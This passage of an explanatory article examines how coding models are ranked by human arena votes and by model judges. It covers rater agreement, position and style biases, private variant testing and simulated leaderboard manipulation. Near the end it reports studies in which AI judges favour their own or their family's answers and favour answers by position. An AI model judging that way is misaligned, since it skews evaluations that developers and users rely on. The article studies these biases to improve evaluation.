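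Wu and colleagues had 21 designers at a large technology company give feedback on generated screens in several ways. Six researchers in human-computer interaction then chose the better screen from the resulting pairs without knowing the designers' preference. When the designers had only picked one of two screens, the researchers agreed with them 49.2% of the time, no better than chance. When a designer had edited a screen to improve it, the researchers preferred the edited version 76.1% of the time.

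The first figure is not as bad as it looks, because an automatic filter had already removed the worst screens, leaving few pairs with an obvious winner, and the designers spent only about 12 seconds on each choice, compared with three and a half minutes on an edit. Wu and colleagues conclude, probably correctly, that richer feedback is less noisy. But an edited pair is also easier to judge because someone has deliberately improved one of the screens.

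Agreement may depend as much on what people are judging as on who they are. Crowdworkers can appear more consistent than experts when their task is easier. Zhu and colleagues analyzed an existing set of rankings in which crowdworkers judged photo-style images from four strong models. Two crowdworkers ordered a pair of images the same way about 65% of the time, compared with 58% for the designers' overall preferences.

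Arena lists "inter-rater reliability" among the elements of Code Arena's scoring, but its description of the system includes no figure. The best available estimate for this kind of voting is the 77.4% from *WebDevJudge*, which comes from the older site and a filtered set of requests.

### What random votes do to a ranking

A modest agreement rate doesn't by itself make a ranking wrong. Suppose model A truly wins 75% of comparisons with model B, but 30% of voters choose at random. A then wins

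0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 50% = 67.5%

of the votes. On the arena's scale, its lead shrinks from about 191 points to 127, but it still leads. Random votes pull every win rate towards 50% and never past it. They do make the difference harder to detect. With 30% random votes, it takes about twice as many votes to reach the same certainty.

A shared bias is more dangerous. In the last column below, the same 30% of voters always choose B, perhaps because its applications look better in the first few seconds.

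| A's true win rate | True lead | Lead with 30% random votes | Lead with 30% always voting for B |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 75% | 191 | 127 | 17 |
| 60% | 70 | 49 | −56 |
| 55% | 35 | 24 | −81 |

A barely keeps first place in the top row and loses it in the other two. The rank spread doesn't show this, just as it doesn't show a faulty sandbox. Checking whether voters agree doesn't help either, because they would agree perfectly if they all had the bias.

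Random votes can also change the ranking if some models get a larger share of them than others. Suppose model A truly beats a third model 75% of the time and model B beats it 72% of the time. If 30% of the votes on A are random but only 10% of those on B, A's measured win rate is 67.5% and B's is 69.8%. This could happen if A's applications load slowly and impatient visitors vote at random. Huang and colleagues cite a case study of Chatbot Arena in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by as many as five ranks, though chance alone can cause shifts of this size where many models have nearly equal scores.

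Huang and colleagues suggest that arenas ask voters how confident they are, so that hesitant votes can count for less. This might help with inattention, but people use such scales very differently. In *DesignPref*, one designer called a screen "much better" in fewer than 1% of comparisons and another did so in 94%. An arena that gave more weight to strong preferences would count the second designer's votes much more heavily, unless it first adjusted for how each person uses the scale. That adjustment requires many votes from the same person, and most visitors cast only a few.

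## What moves votes besides quality

A developer's reputation could easily bias votes, so Arena hides the models' names until after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the rankings. Arena also discards conversations in which a visitor tries to make a model reveal its identity. These conversations accounted for less than 4% of votes in July 2025.

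### Position and earlier conversation

In May 2026, Arena reported two biases in the comparisons it had begun inserting into direct chats. Voters favored the model on the left of the screen. They also favored models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the same conversation.

Arena corrected for these biases by adding two terms to the Bradley-Terry fit. If model i is on the left and model j is on the right, the formula becomes

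P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((sⱼ − sᵢ − b·d − c·o)/400))

d is 1 if the comparison came from a direct chat and 0 otherwise, so b is the advantage, in points, of being on the left in those chats. The same-company advantage is c. Arena does not give the exact coding of o, but the simplest choice is 1 if only the left model is from the same company as the model in the earlier conversation, −1 if only the right one is, and 0 otherwise. The fit estimates b, c and the scores together from the votes, so the scores describe how the models would compare without either advantage.

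Suppose two models are equally good, but the one on the left wins 53% of votes. Then b is 400 × log₁₀(53/47), or about 21 points. This advantage does little harm if the site chooses sides at random, because each model gets it about half the time. Even a model that appeared on the left in 60% of its comparisons would gain only about 4 points.

The same-company advantage doesn't cancel in this way, because some companies' models are much more popular in direct chats. Suppose this advantage is also worth 21 points. If a model from A's company wrote the earlier replies in 40% of the comparisons between A and B, and one from B's company did in 5%, A gains about 7 points. Some of this preference may be reasonable, since people may want an answer that fits the conversation so far. But it would still be wrong to rate A as better in general just because more people were already using its company's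 models.

Scale AI, a data company with its own chat leaderboard, faces this problem in every comparison because one of the two models is always the one the user was already talking to. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar solution, which adds one term for position and another for the current model.

Arena made its corrections on the text, vision, search and document leaderboards. Its changelog had listed no correction for Code Arena, and no estimate of position bias there, by late October 2026. The corrections may be unnecessary if Code Arena receives few votes from direct chats. But trying two applications takes longer than reading two answers, and voters who lose patience may test the second one less thoroughly. Arena could check this by comparing how often the left-hand and right-hand applications win.

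### Length and formatting

Voters on chat leaderboards prefer long, well-formatted answers. In Scale AI's data, the left-hand answer won 20% of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Longer answers may win because they contain more useful information, or only because they look more thorough.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a correction called style control. It adds terms to the fit for differences in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists. The length term is based on

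(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

so that a difference of 20 tokens counts for more between short answers. It is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500.

The fit can separate a model's strength from the usual length of its answers because the same model writes longer answers to some requests than to others. If a model tends to win more often when its answer is relatively long, part of its success is attributed to length. Suppose A leads B by 60 points, and A's answers are typically 600 tokens long while B's are 400, which makes the length term 0.2. If the fitted value of a full unit of this term is 200 points, length accounts for 40 points of A's lead, leaving 20.

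Length mattered far more than the other features. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

Scale AI found similarly large changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth after corrections for length, formatting and loading time. OpenAI's o3 rose from ninth to fifth when Scale AI corrected for formatting alone. o3 often omitted the markup that the site displays as headings and lists, and Scale AI had chosen not to ask for it in the prompt, so the correction partly offsets an effect of the harness.

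Style control can also remove real differences in quality from the scores. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning question where showing the steps makes an answer both longer and better. Their analysis can't separate voters' preference for length from their preference for the steps, because nobody varied one while keeping the other fixed. They proposed randomized trials to separate the two.

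A correction for style that works on one kind of task may not work on another. In August 2025, Arena stopped using style control by default on its web search leaderboard because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat.

### When appearance is part of the request

Subtracting the effect of features such as colors, animations and the amount of code from Code Arena votes would also remove credit for following instructions, because users often ask for these features. Arena quotes a request for a Windows 95 desktop with draggable windows, a start menu and a taskbar, and another for a "fully animated cyberpunk UI" for Google Drive. A model that draws a convincing Windows 95 taskbar has done part of the first task, so style control shouldn't treat the taskbar as mere style.

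Code length is no better a measure of style. A chess game that handles castling, promotion and stalemate needs more code than one that doesn't, so controlling for length would penalize models for writing more complete games. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang object to their own method on the grounds that length and quality can have a common cause, and this objection applies even more strongly to code.

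There is still a good argument for some kind of correction, because an attractive design can win votes from people who never notice that castling is broken in a chess game. Developers who learn that gradients and animations win votes can raise their models' scores without making the applications work better. Someone choosing a model for a company's internal tools might reasonably want a ranking that this strategy doesn't affect.

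But a single correction for all requests would serve that person badly. Suppose visual polish is worth 100 points on bakery websites and 20 on calculators. A fit with one polish term might estimate 60 for both, which removes too little of the effect from bakery websites and too much from calculators. Estimating a separate effect for each category would help, but it still would not show how much of the 100 points reflects what the users wanted.

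Web pages make it easier to run the missing randomized trial. Researchers could give one working chess game a plain design and an elaborate one, then let people vote between them. They could then repeat the test with a broken rule in the elaborate version and see how many voters notice. This would measure how strongly appearance affects votes and how often it hides faults, though how much appearance should count would remain a matter of opinion.

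It is probably better to report appearance separately than to subtract its effect from the scores. BigCodeArena already lets voters judge several qualities one at a time, and Arena plans to add a breakdown by visual quality to Code Arena. Corrections within the fit are easier to defend for things no user asked for, such as which side of the screen a response appears on.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

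Developers can also influence a ranking by choosing which model to enter. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Chatbot Arena, and users were puzzled that it seemed worse than models ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, TechCrunch had suggested this was because Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one users had.

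Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 anonymous variants on the site before the release. Google had tested 10 between January and March, and academic laboratories had tested none. Meta also had 16 variants on the vision leaderboard. The paper did not count private models on the coding leaderboards, so its figures do not show how common private testing was there. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Chatbot Arena.

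A developer who tests several variants and publishes the best score can gain in two ways. One is luck. Even if all the variants are equally good, their scores contain random errors, and the highest score is likely to have an error in its favor. The table shows the expected gain, assuming that 35% of votes are ties, as on Chatbot Arena, and that the opponents' scores are known:

| Variants tested | Expected gain with 1,000 votes each | Expected gain with 3,000 votes each |
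|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 5 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 14 points | 8 points |
| 27 | 18 points | 10 points |
| 50 | 20 points | 12 points |

In its reply, Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points for 50 variants and 3,000 votes, which agrees well with the last row. It added, correctly, that this gain disappears as new votes arrive, but another 3,000 votes only halve it if the old votes stay in the fit.

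The other gain comes from real differences between the variants, and new votes do not remove it. Its size depends on how much the variants differ, which Singh and colleagues had to assume in their simulation. They report inconsistent gains, about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. Arena objected that the assumed differences were arbitrary. It also argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

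As an experiment, Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model on the live site. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That must be true, since the models were identical, but a developer allowed to publish only the higher score would still have gained four places. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

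Arena has the better argument about the size of the gain from luck, since ten points matter only where scores are already close. The gain from real differences between variants is more troubling. A developer that tests 27 variants can publish the score of the one that suits Arena's voters best, while a rival may have tested only one, and readers of the ranking can't see the difference.

### Who receives the votes and prompts

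Singh and colleagues also found that Arena showed some companies' models much more often than others. On their busiest days, individual Google and OpenAI models appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while no model from Reka, a small startup, exceeded 3.3%. They estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data.

Arena said it shows the best models more often, whichever company makes them, to give visitors a better experience. It also disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models, saying the true share was 40.9%. This dispute is mostly about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models with public weights but not fully open training. Together these make 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

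Unequal exposure need not bias the scores, since Arena weights the votes to compensate, but it gives some developers more user requests to train on. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a 500-prompt benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses a model judge instead of human votes, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a model would gain on the actual leaderboard. It is still good evidence that a model can learn to do well on the kinds of requests that Arena's visitors make.

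### The rules now

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* policy, in force since April 30, 2026, still lets developers test several unreleased variants. Each variant appears under its own anonymous label and normally collects at least 1,000 votes. Arena then gives the developer the result privately, and the developer can also withdraw a variant early. But once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test or hide the score.

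Other rules address the Llama 4 problem. A developer that offers a model on Arena before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same version. If the released model is different, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it has evaluated the model again.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish the scores of all private variants and to limit how many a developer could test at once, suggesting three. The current policy does neither. It does provide a public list of retired models, which addresses another of their complaints. They had counted 205 models that had practically stopped appearing, while Arena officially listed only 47 as retired.

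Arena has also changed its rule on preliminary scores. In 2025, it planned to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The current rule covers every model tested anonymously before release, so more models get the label. The label now stays until a model has "enough" new votes, but readers don't know how many that is.

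Arena sells evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, so it has a commercial interest in staying on good terms with the companies it ranks. It reports reaching annualized revenue of $100 million within eight months. This interest makes precise public rules more important, because outsiders can check whether Arena follows a limit of three variants but not whether it has treated everyone reasonably.

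### How this differs from training on public tests

A developer can also try many variants on a test suite and publish the best result. On a public benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified, it can do this privately, as many times as it likes. Arena can at least count the variants, because developers need its visitors to score them. However, once a developer releases a model, outsiders can check its benchmark score by running it on the same 500 tasks, whereas checking an arena score independently would require thousands of new votes.

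A model can memorize the fix for a SWE-bench task. New requests on Code Arena have no fixed answer to memorize, but a model can learn what voters tend to like, such as a particular style of page, and use it for every request. This is harder to detect than memorization, and partly legitimate, since making things people like is a real ability. It becomes a problem when the features that win a quick vote are of little use to someone who keeps using the application.

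Open-ended requests can also repeat, as the sample prompts on WebDev Arena did, and a developer could have trained a model on those prompts. Arena has since limited how many votes it keeps for the most frequent prompts. The stricter version of this filter, introduced in July 2025, removed about 10% of all votes.

### Deliberate manipulation

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when people deliberately try to raise a model's ranking. Its analysis starts from a connection between the Bradley-Terry model and the Borda count, the voting rule from the *WebCoderBench* survey. The Borda count gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it.

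The connection arises because the best fit reproduces each model's total wins. If every pair receives the same number of votes, the fit therefore ranks the models by total wins. When the votes reflect complete rankings, this is also the order of their Borda points.

A known weakness of the Borda count is that the order of two candidates can depend on a third. Suppose three voters rank three chess games A, B, C, and two others rank them B, C, A. Game A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins. But three of the five voters prefer A to B, so A would have won without C.

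Which models are included in an arena can affect its rankings even if everyone is honest. When Fleisig and colleagues removed one family of models from a set of about 100,000 public votes on 55 chat models, the remaining models sometimes moved one to four places relative to each other. Removing the same number of votes at random produced some of these shifts, but not all.

They then simulated three kinds of manipulation on the same data: dishonest votes, requests chosen to suit one model, and extra models added to the ranking. Each could raise some models by as many as 15 to 20 places. Combining the last two raised one model by 45 places, though only nine models rose by more than ten. The researchers didn't try any of this on a live leaderboard, and the simulations of dishonest voting assume that voters know which models they are judging.

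The number of places a model moves can exaggerate the change in its score. Models moved most easily when many others scored slightly higher, because a few more points could put them ahead of the whole group. Readers who treat models with overlapping rank spreads as tied are less likely to be misled. But companies advertise their rank, so even a small change in score can be valuable to them.

Larger leaderboards are safer, but they can still be manipulated. Fleisig and colleagues found that the amount of manipulation needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes. They consider leaderboards with about 100,000 votes vulnerable and give coding as an example, but Code Arena had almost four times as many votes in June 2026. Small changes near the top may take much less effort. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a few hundred dishonest votes among 1.7 million significantly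 changed the leading ranks.

### Defenses

To make dishonest voting harder, Arena has since September 2025 removed votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. Scale AI admits only verified users and limits each to one account. In Scale AI's data, people with fewer than 20 comparisons supplied 95.3% of the total, so no small group of heavy users dominated the ranking. But requiring an account may discourage casual visitors, and coordinated voting can still be hard to detect.

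Scale AI also refuses to give outsiders the votes behind its ranking, or similar data less than 60 days old. This makes it harder for developers to train for the leaderboard, but also prevents independent researchers from checking the results. Arena publishes part of its data, which allowed Fleisig and colleagues to run their simulations.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest correcting for skewed requests by sorting them into groups and giving each group the same total weight. A large number of similar requests would then have little effect on the overall score. But someone has to choose the groups. If games and company websites each count as one group, they have equal influence, however many people ask for each. Choosing the mix of requests may be better than leaving it to chance, but the choice will favor some models over others.

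Leaderboards can limit the number of similar models that one developer enters. Fleisig and colleagues also tested a change to the fit that gives more weight to wins by models that do well in head-to-head comparisons. With this change, the largest gain from adding models fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

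## Model judges that read code and screenshots

Code Arena needs thousands of votes to rank a new model precisely, and each vote takes a visitor some time. A model judge is a language model that scores outputs or chooses between them in place of a person. It is much faster than a human voter and can evaluate responses to any set of requests that a benchmark's designers choose. However, most model judges infer how an application behaves from its code, often with a screenshot, without ever using it.

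### Scoring one application or comparing two

A model judge can score each application separately. In *WebDevJudge*, Li and colleagues gave the judge the request, the application's code and a list of criteria, plus a screenshot of the opening page if the judge could read images. The criteria covered functionality, interface, code quality and interactivity, and the judge rated several aspects of each from 1 to 5. The researchers then compared the two applications' total scores to determine which one the judge preferred.

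The alternative is to show the judge the code and screenshots of both applications at once. In the main experiment, the judge still rated each application on the same points, and the higher total still won, but the judge could now see the other application while rating each one.

A judge that scores programs one at a time can miss bugs it might notice when comparing two programs. Suppose a judge reads the code of a chess game that lets a king castle out of check. The castling code looks sensible, so the judge gives the game a 4 for functionality, and later gives the same score to a game that handles castling correctly. If it sees both games together, it may notice that only one of them tests whether the king is in check before allowing it to castle.

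But comparing every pair of models takes far more judgments than scoring each model separately. With 90 models and 600 requests, separate scoring takes 54,000 judgments, while comparing all 4,005 pairs takes about 2.4 million.

### The 654 pairs of *WebDevJudge*

Li and colleagues tested 17 models, mostly from 2025, on the 654 pairs that experts had labeled after using the running applications. The table gives the agreement rate with those labels for some of the models:

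| Judge | Scored separately | Compared in pairs |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.9% | 70.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.2% | 70.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 55.8% | 68.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 59.9% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.3% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 45.0% | 54.7% |
| Human experts | – | 84.6% |

Pairwise comparison raised agreement by more than 8 points on average. The best judge was still about 14 points below the human experts, and larger models seemed to level off at around 70%. GPT-4.1 trailed the humans by 10 points on games and other apps, and by 20 points on the group that includes clones, simulations and digital tools.

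Ties make these figures hard to interpret. Of the 654 labels, 109 are ties, so a judge that never called a tie could match at most 83.3% of them. GPT-4.1 matched 460. If none of those were ties, it chose the right winner in 84% of the 545 pairs that had one. If they included all 109 ties, it chose the right winner in only 64%. The first case would mean that GPT-4.1 is good at picking winners but bad at judging when a difference is too small to count. As described earlier, the human experts had the same trouble before they received guidelines.

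Scoring each application separately can also produce too many ties. *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (2026) tested judges on 200 pairs from WebDev Arena in which the voter had chosen a winner. A judge that scored several qualities agreed with voters 43.3% more often than one that gave each application a single score from 1 to 10. Adding up several ratings gives more possible totals, so fewer pairs tie.

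### What helps a judge and what doesn't

Li and colleagues also varied the judges' instructions. Some judges gave a preference without criteria, others used the 1-to-5 ratings, and others went through the yes-or-no rubric for each request. When judges compared two applications, all three methods gave similar agreement rates, though models that reason before answering did better without criteria.

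When judges scored outputs separately, the rubric worked much better than the ratings, partly because "shows whose turn it is" is easier to answer consistently than "rate the interface from 1 to 5". Judges with the rubric also had an advantage because the experts had used the same rubrics to make the labels. Even with this advantage, the rubric helped surprisingly little when judges compared pairs, possibly because a judge can't check many of the items by reading code, however clearly they are written.

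Code was more useful to the judges than screenshots. In pairwise comparison, GPT-4.1 agreed with the labels 60.6% of the time with only screenshots, 69.6% with only code and 70.3% with both. When it scored each output separately, adding a screenshot to the code lowered its agreement by about 2 points.

Screenshots are probably more useful than they appear here, because Li and colleagues had removed applications that opened on a blank page, a failure that a screenshot reveals immediately. Still, a screenshot of a chess game's opening position shows the colors and shapes of the pieces but not whether they can move.

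### Features that exist only in the code

Reading code has its own weakness, because a judge can credit an application with features that don't work. Li and colleagues measured this with 502 smaller tests of whether a user could carry out a particular task in a web application. Given only the code, GPT-4.1 recognized 90% of the possible tasks, but 28% of the tasks it judged possible were not. For example, a chess game's code might contain a correct function for promoting pawns that the rest of the program never calls. A judge that finds the function may pass the game even though players can't promote pawns.

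Model judges can also be too literal. One rubric required a row for rating "Demonstration" with stars. The application had a row called "Presentation" that served the same purpose, and the instructions were to accept equivalent features even if the text differed. The model judge still rejected the row, which a human had accepted.

A judge that reads a requirement too literally makes the same mistake as a test suite that rejects a correct chess game for calling its function `getMoves` instead of `legalMoves`. Avoiding such mistakes is one of the main reasons to use a model judge for open-ended tasks. A strict test would reject every application with the wrong name, while a judge may reject only some of them. This inconsistency spares some correct applications, but it also makes the problem harder for an auditor to find and fix.

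### Swapping the order

If a judge compares two applications on their merits, it should give the same verdict when they appear in the opposite order. Li and colleagues checked this for three models, which simply gave a preference:

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favored the first | Favored the second |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.6% | 5.7% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.1% | 11.6% | 4.3% |
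| GPT-4.1 | 83.3% | 0.9% | 15.8% |

The judges had instructions to ignore the order. Ties were no more common than wins or losses among the inconsistent verdicts, so the inconsistencies weren't limited to close calls.

Swapping the order of the two applications changed the agreement rates by at most about 1.5 points. The labels contain almost as many wins for the first application as for the second, so a judge that favors the second gains about as many correct verdicts as it loses. Position bias can still distort a ranking if one model always appears in the same place. If GPT-4.1 judged two equally good models and always saw model A second, A could win up to 57% of the comparisons, which would put its arena score 52 points ahead.

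The usual remedy for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments. Chi and colleagues average the agreement of the two verdicts. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, count a pair as a tie if the judge picks a different winner in each order. They tested five judges, including several 2026 models, on 4,000 pairs of chat answers. The judges gave consistent verdicts for 78.5% to 89.4% of pairs, so position still affects newer models, at least on text.

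Random variation between runs could explain some of this inconsistency, but not Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's. That model gave identical final verdicts on every pair that Han and Kim repeated, but was consistent across the two orders in only 85.8% of cases.

### Showing the judge what the program does

Zhuo and colleagues turned the votes from BigCodeArena into BigCodeReward, a test of model judges. Each judge saw the user's messages and the two final answers, and had to predict which answer the voter had preferred or whether the voter had called a tie. A vote of "both bad" counted as a tie. The judges did this once with only the code and once with the code and its execution results, such as error logs, plots and screenshots.

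The execution results helped 13 of the 15 models. The best, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, improved from 58.7% to 66.2%, and GPT-4o from 54.6% to 63.8%. But InternVL3-78B fell from 57.3% to 46.8%, and its smaller version from 55.9% to 48.0%. The table shows how the effect varied by task:

| Type of task | Average gain of the 13 models that improved overall | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, without and with results | InternVL3-78B, without and with results |
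|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Diagrams | 14 points | 56.4% → 76.5% | 49.7% → 39.2% |
| Scientific computing | 7 points | 57.4% → 63.7% | 54.8% → 46.6% |
| Problem solving | 7 points | 52.2% → 63.1% | 50.7% → 54.5% |
| Games | 5 points | 58.8% → 68.8% | 60.0% → 47.0% |
| Web design | 3 points | 61.6% → 65.8% | 60.0% → 42.9% |
| Creative coding | 3 points | 67.1% → 71.6% | 65.5% → 45.0% |

The large gain for diagrams makes sense because one image shows the entire result. A website screenshot shows only the first view, and most of what a voter does with the site happens after that view.

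InternVL3-78B improved on problem solving, where the results are often text, and got worse on everything else. It may have trouble with several images at once, though Zhuo and colleagues do not establish the cause. More evidence does not always make a judge better, so benchmark designers need to test their judge with exactly the inputs it will receive.

These accuracies measure how often a judge agrees with a single vote from an ordinary user, not how often it is correct. The experts in *WebDevJudge* matched the original voter only 53% of the time when ties counted, so even a perfect judge of quality would probably score well below 100% here too.

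### AutoCodeArena

To rank models without voters, Zhuo and colleagues built AutoCodeArena from 600 BigCodeArena requests, chosen so that each topic had the same share as in the real conversations. A ranking takes four steps:

1. The model under test answers all 600 requests, and a local sandbox runs its code.
2. For each request, a judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compares the result with GPT-4.1's result for the same request.
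3. A Bradley-Terry fit turns the verdicts into a score for each model.
4. The bootstrap gives a confidence interval for each model's win rate against GPT-4.1.

GPT-4.1 serves only as the baseline against which the other models are compared, so adding a model takes 600 comparisons no matter how many are already ranked. GPT-5 came first by a clear margin, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 tied for second.

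With a single opponent, the Bradley-Terry fit adds nothing to the win rates, because it ranks the models in the same order. It also can't show whether model A would beat model B directly, since A might be better at exploiting GPT-4.1's weaknesses and still lose to B.

A fixed baseline also becomes less useful as models improve. If one model beats GPT-4.1 on 95% of requests and another on 96%, the second wins only six more of the 600 requests, yet its score would be about 41 points higher. Most current models are far better than GPT-4.1, so a ranking of them would depend on a few unusual losses. Replacing the baseline solves this, but the new scores are not comparable with the old ones.

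The judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was also less accurate than some alternatives. When given execution results, it matched 62.2% of the votes in BigCodeReward, fewer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

### A judge trained on votes

Arena takes another approach with AutoEval, which gives new models a provisional score before enough people have voted. Its judge is a reward model, a model trained to give each output a number so that outputs people preferred get higher numbers. If two applications get r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a voter prefers the first is

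e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to single outputs. If two outputs score 1.2 and 0.8, for example, the first has a predicted 60% chance of winning, which AutoEval counts as 0.6 of a vote. It combines these partial votes with human votes for the other models and calculates an arena score in the usual way.

The reward model scores each output separately, the method that worked badly in *WebDevJudge*. But training on millions of votes gives its scores a common scale, whereas a general-purpose model has to set a new scale every time. Arena reports that, on text, its reward model predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than Gemini 3 and GPT-5 do.

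Arena trained a version of AutoEval on data up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on models released later. The rank correlation between its scores and those from human votes was above 0.98. When two models were more than 10 points apart, AutoEval put them in the right order over 90% of the time, although a 10-point lead means winning only 51.4% of votes. A judge can be wrong about many individual pairs and still rank models well if its errors don't favor particular models.

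AutoEval also covers Code Arena, but Arena doesn't report a separate accuracy figure for code. A judge trained to imitate voters will also imitate their mistakes. If most voters don't notice that castling is broken in a chess game, the reward model learns not to penalize it.

Judges that read only code can introduce a bias toward longer programs, even though the user may never look at the code. Chi and colleagues trained two models to write web applications, one with a reward model that was given only the code and the other with a reward model that was given only recordings of the application in use. The second model wrote 35.7% less code, and its build failure rate was 7.2 percentage points lower.

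### Judges that prefer their own work

Arena's *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (September 30, 2026) found that model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. The increase is relative, so if people chose a model's responses 40% of the time, the model would choose them 68% of the time.

Han and Kim describe a study in which Arena had 12 models judge 1,460 English-language comparisons from its text leaderboard and compared their verdicts with the human votes. In some comparisons, the judge had written one of the two answers. Most judges favored their own answers and those of other models from the same family. The judges agreed with one another far more often than with the voter. Even when all 12 chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

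That last figure doesn't show whether the judges or the voter was right. All 12 judges could share a bias, or the voter could have been careless, and with only one vote per comparison, it's impossible to tell which.

It is also hard to tell how much self-preference is unfair, because a model may pick its own answer when that answer is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, address this with tasks that have checkable answers, including code generation. Checking the answers distinguishes a judge that correctly picks its own working program over a broken one from a judge that wrongly picks its own broken program over a working one.

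Even those errors may not come from favoritism, because a model that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognize a wrong solution, whoever wrote it. When Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, only 51% of earlier findings of self-preference remained statistically significant.

Arena's comparison with human votes accounts for quality as voters see it, so it is good evidence that judges and voters use different criteria. A judge may favor the same features in the code it scores as it produces in the code it writes. The reason matters little for a ranking, because the judge's own family gains points either way. Zhuo and colleagues therefore left the judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, out of AutoCodeArena's ranking, but they kept Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from the same family. The shared second place of these two models may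 be too high. GPT-5's lead over them can't be due to family preference, which may even have made the lead too small.

### Changing the judge changes the ranking

Han and Kim's experiment shows how much the choice of judge can matter. Their 4,000 comparisons involved nine chat models, which form 36 pairs, and every comparison had a human vote for one of the answers. They ranked the nine models once from the human votes and once from each judge's verdicts:

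| Judge | Pairs of models in the same order as in the human ranking | Treatment of its own company's models, compared with voters |
|---|---:|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34 of 36 | Favored |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34 of 36 | Disfavored |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30 of 36 | Favored |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | Favored |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 of 36 | No clear difference |

A random order would match 18 of the 36 pairs on average, so GPT-6 Luna's ranking was barely better than chance at reproducing the voters' order. GPT-6 Luna strongly favored Anthropic's models but showed no preference for OpenAI's, so excluding models from the judge's own company would not have removed this bias.

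A majority vote of all five judges put 32 pairs in the right order, fewer than either of the best two judges did alone. Collecting more verdicts also did not reliably help. Of the 23 pairs where voters had a clear preference, Claude Opus 5.5 did not reliably match that preference on eight, even with the largest samples tested.

These results concern text, and nine models are too few to compare judges precisely. The two larger Claude models agree less with voters but aren't necessarily worse judges, because a stronger model may detect errors that voters miss.

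Judges may also share a preference for certain formatting. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested five models on general text and found that style affected their verdicts far more than position did. Most preferred answers with headings and lists to plain prose. Some favored longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favored shorter ones, so a style correction designed for one judge might make another worse.

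### Judges from 2026

Nobody appears to have published results for 2026 models on *WebDevJudge*'s 654 pairs, so there is no direct evidence that the gap to human experts has closed. The 2026 models are much better programmers than those of 2025, but that doesn't guarantee they can predict which application a person will prefer.

Chi and colleagues ran the closest test, using 6,858 Code Arena votes, excluding ties. Gemini 3 Flash chose the same application as the voter 65.6% of the time from the code alone and 67.6% with a screenshot. Agreement rose to 69.1% when a browser agent tried the applications first. GPT-5.6 Luna did about equally well with all three kinds of evidence, possibly because it makes little use of images. A small reward model that Chi and colleagues trained on 20,160 earlier votes matched the voter's choice 68.2% of the time from code alone.

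By comparison, the experts in *WebDevJudge* chose the same winner as the original voter 77.4% of the time. That suggests room for improvement, but the datasets are too different to measure the gap. Chi and colleagues kept only applications that built successfully, and newer applications are probably closer to each other in quality. They also chose the two judges partly because they were cheap, so the results are weak evidence of how well the strongest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, would judge.

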